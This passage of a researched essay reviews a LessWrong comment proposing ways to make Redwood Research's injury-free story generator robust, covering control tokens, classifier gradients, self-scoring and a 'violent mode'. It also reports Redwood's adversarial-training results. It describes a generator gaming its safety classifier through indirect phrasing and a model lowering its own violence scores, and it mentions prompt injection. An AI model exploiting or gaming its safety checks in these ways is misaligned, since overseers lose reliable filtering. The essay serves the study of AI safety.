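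The account is probably the researcher's, but only the name and subject matter connect the two, and the profile page gives no employer or biography. The commenter clearly knew the field, and mentioned prompt tuning, a close relative of the prefix tuning that Drain and colleagues tested at Microsoft. Shlegeris's post also thanks Shauna Kravec, who later worked with Drain on Anthropic's reinforcement-learning infrastructure. These details suggest that the commenter was Drain, but many other people had the same knowledge and knew people at Redwood.

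### What Redwood was trying to do

Shlegeris and colleagues wanted a model that could continue any piece of fiction without ever describing an injury. They also wanted the stories to stay good enough that readers would prefer the safe version to the ordinary one about half the time. They focused on the worst case because there might be some behaviour that a future AI system must never engage in, in which case a low average rate of failure wouldn't be good enough.

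Redwood planned two steps. First, contractors labelled continuations of fan fiction by whether anyone got hurt, and the team trained a classifier on the labels. The system then generated continuations until the classifier rated one as safe enough. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* explains that this can work even for an action scene, because in some continuations the hero will happen to be saved at the last minute. The second step was to train the generator itself to write safe text, since generating and rejecting many drafts is slow. Redwood expected to use reinforcement learning for this, with the classifier's score as the reward.

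Early versions of the classifier made some bad mistakes. They approved "I dropped my baby as I ran." They also approved "It had the effect that you'd expect" as the continuation of a prompt in which the narrator shoots at a man. Shlegeris was more forgiving when the generator also failed to recognize that someone had been hurt. In the shooting example, the generator apparently did recognize it, because its later text treated the man as injured.

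### Marking where the harmless text begins

The commenter first suggested putting a special token, often called a control token, between the prompt and the model's own continuation, and cited CTRL, a 2019 language model, for the terminology. A prompt might, for example, end in the middle of a sword fight. Without the token, the model gets one continuous story and has to learn both that violence is common in fiction and that it should never write any. The token lets it learn instead that violence is common before the token and absent after it.

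According to the comment, this would also let the team train on the prompts themselves, at less of a "safety penalty". That probably means writing quality would suffer less, because the model could keep learning from violent fiction without learning to produce it after the marker. The commenter also thought the marker would let people use the model interactively, instead of for one-off continuations.

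This is easy and inexpensive to try, but it works only as well as the model has learned to follow the marker. The model can still write violence, and a prompt that stops just as a knife comes down might be enough to make it do so despite the marker. Redwood wanted a model that would avoid violence even when given that kind of prompt.

### Training the generator through the classifier

In reinforcement learning, the generator would get one score for a whole passage, which gives little information about which words made it violent. The second suggestion was to use a classifier that reads from left to right, so that the team could "backpropagate through to the generator". Backpropagation calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would change the score, so the team could directly adjust the generator to make its text less violent.

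Any neural classifier has a gradient, so it doesn't strictly need to read from left to right. Reading that way has the advantage of producing a score after every token, in the order the generator writes.

The harder problem is that the gradient is interrupted between the two models. Suppose the generator gives "hugged" a probability of 60% and "stabbed" 40%, then picks "hugged" at random. If a small adjustment lowers "stabbed" to 39%, the text still contains "hugged", so the classifier's score stays the same. The gradient through the chosen word is therefore zero, even though the adjustment made the model safer.

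The team could get around this by skipping the choice and giving the classifier a blend of 60% of the numbers that represent "hugged" and 40% of those that represent "stabbed". But the blend doesn't match any real word, so a classifier trained on real text might score it inaccurately. Alternatively, they could calculate the expected violence of the next token, Σ *pᵢvᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i* and *vᵢ* is its violence score. This changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a usable gradient. But it covers only the next token, and an injury can take a whole sentence to become clear.

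Even with a perfect gradient, the generator could learn to exploit the classifier. The classifier gave "It had the effect that you'd expect" a good score, so a generator trained against it might learn to describe shootings in this indirect way. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, but a generator trained with a gradient would probably find the loopholes faster. The preference model in Anthropic's coding experiment had a mild version of this problem, as it overrated some incorrect functions.

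### Using one model as both writer and judge

The third suggestion was to have the generator also act as the classifier. For each possible next token, it would give a violence score as well as a probability. The commenter thought this would make the model more interpretable, since researchers could see when it rated its own text as violent and how it rated the alternatives.

The scores could also help the team find failures. Shlegeris reported that less than 1% of randomly chosen fan-fiction excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so random sampling would waste most of the labellers' time. The commenter proposed favouring tokens with a high value of violence × probability.

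As an illustration, suppose "stabbed" has a violence score of 0.9 and a probability of 0.02, while "grabbed" has a violence score of 0.3 and a probability of 0.4. The products are 0.018 and 0.12, so the search would explore "grabbed" first. It is the less violent word, but the model is 20 times more likely to write it, and the scene may well turn nasty afterwards. (These products are also what the two words would add to the expected violence in the formula above.)

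The Redwood failures that worried Shlegeris most were injuries that the generator understood but the classifier missed. Combining the models could help with these, because a classifier built into the generator could use the generator's understanding and might have caught the shooting.

The disadvantage is that the two would miss the same things. If the model doesn't treat dropping a baby as an injury, the violence score will be low and the search will overlook it. Shlegeris made a more general version of this objection, that any trick for finding the classifier's mistakes could be built into the classifier, leaving only the mistakes the trick can't find.

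Combining the second and third suggestions creates another difficulty. If training rewards a model for lowering its own violence score, the model can either write less violent stories or give violent stories lower scores. The team would need to keep the scorer fixed, for example by using a frozen copy of the model, or keep training it on human labels.

### Adding a violent mode

The last suggestion was to train the model, or a second one, to write violent text after a different control token. The team could then compare how likely a passage was in the violent and harmless modes.

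Suppose a passage has a probability of 1 in a million in violent mode and 1 in 100 million in harmless mode. Both probabilities are tiny, as they are for almost any particular passage, but the first is 100 times the second, which is strong but not conclusive evidence that the passage is violent. If only one passage in 1,000 is violent, this evidence raises the odds that this one is from 1:999 to 100:999, which is still only about a 9% chance.

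The commenter was also curious about passages that were much more likely in both modes than in a neutral one, since these might be borderline cases worth showing to a human. Another suggestion was to add a term to the training loss that pushes the harmless mode away from the violent one. A crude penalty would also discourage ordinary words like "the" and "said", which make up most of a fight scene. Comparing the violent mode with the neutral mode would help single out the distinctively violent words.

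Another reader of Shlegeris's post had asked whether Redwood had tried something similar, generating only violent continuations and checking which ones the classifier missed. Redwood replied that "if we knew how to define 'violent', we'd already be done". A violent mode trained on the same labels as the classifier would probably produce the kinds of violence the classifier already recognised. I think this is the most serious objection to the fourth suggestion, though the violent mode could still have been an easy source of ordinary training examples.

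The commenter also didn't expect this last idea to scale to "more agenty models that aren't language models". This is the closest the comment comes to a view about more advanced AI.

### What happened to these ideas

Redwood mostly worked on the classifier. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used adversarial training, which is searching for examples that a model gets wrong and training it on them. Their examples came from people working unaided, from automatic paraphrasing, and from people using a tool that helped them rewrite passages. After this training, contractors took about twice as long to find a new mistake. The time rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it.

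On ordinary prompts, filtering cut the share of continuations with an injury from 2.4% to about 0.002%. That figure is an average, and a determined person could still beat the filter in under an hour. Redwood later added a note to its announcement, calling the results "somewhat weak" and the original tone too positive. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), the team said it had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced a continuation with an injury, but had not managed to.

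Redwood then moved to simpler problems, where it expected to learn faster. Finetuning the generator would have meant almost starting again. Redwood therefore doesn't seem to have tested the suggestions about training the generator, so the project's disappointing results aren't evidence against them.

Control tokens, at least, have become standard in chat models, which use them to separate a developer's instructions, a user's message and the model's own answer. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, a guide for developers, says they make models more robust to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model is asked to read. This is the same basic idea as the commenter's marker, but it solves a different problem, because marking who wrote a piece of text doesn't stop a model from writing something harmful itself.

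A more recent research proposal is closer to the third suggestion. It would train a model to produce a "red flag" token when it judges that someone is using its abilities unsafely. The researchers argue that removing every dangerous ability is unrealistic, because many skills can be either useful or harmful and a model could relearn a harmful skill from harmless ones. They meant the token to complement ordinary safety training. A model can still misjudge its own output, as in Redwood's case. There is no sign that the LessWrong comment influenced this work or Mistral's.

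### Other public statements

There seems to be no public talk, interview or essay by Drain about AI risk or AI policy. The LessWrong account has two posts, neither about safety. One is about printed books of blogger Scott Alexander's writing.

The other, *A Solution to the Unexpected Hanging Problem*, is about a judge who tells a prisoner that the hanging will be a surprise, on a day from Monday to Friday next week. The post measures surprise in bits, as log₂(1/*p*) for an event of probability *p*. If the judge decides by a coin toss each morning from Monday to Thursday, a hanging on any of those days gives the prisoner one bit of surprise. The prisoner has only a one in 16 chance of reaching Friday, when the hanging would be no surprise. The post also explains that language models are trained to minimise the same quantity. This is another small reason to think the account belongs to a machine-learning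 researcher, but it has no bearing on AI risk.

That leaves the papers, which often state opinions about safety as "we believe". These statements are weak evidence of what any one author believes, because researchers become authors by contributing to the work, for example by training the code models, whether or not they agree with the introduction. Someone who mildly disagrees with a paragraph may ask for a change, but is unlikely to give up credit for months of work over it.

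A name on a paper's author list is weak evidence that the person agrees with a particular claim in it. To use invented numbers, suppose 95% of contributors who agree with a claim stay on the list, and so do 90% of those who mildly disagree. Seeing a name there should then raise the chance that the person agrees from 50% to only about 51%. The evidence would be stronger if the claim were so objectionable that people who disagreed would refuse to sign it, or if two or three people had written a short paper together. In Shlegeris's post, by contrast, Shlegeris writes in the first person and warns, "My coworkers probably disagree with me about various things here."

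People sign open letters to express a view, but these letters have a similar problem. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought this was a strength because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

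The signatories disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". If Drain signed, that would be evidence of little beyond support for the request. The absence of Drain's name would be even less informative. A copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), included 1,134 people on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, and about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed.
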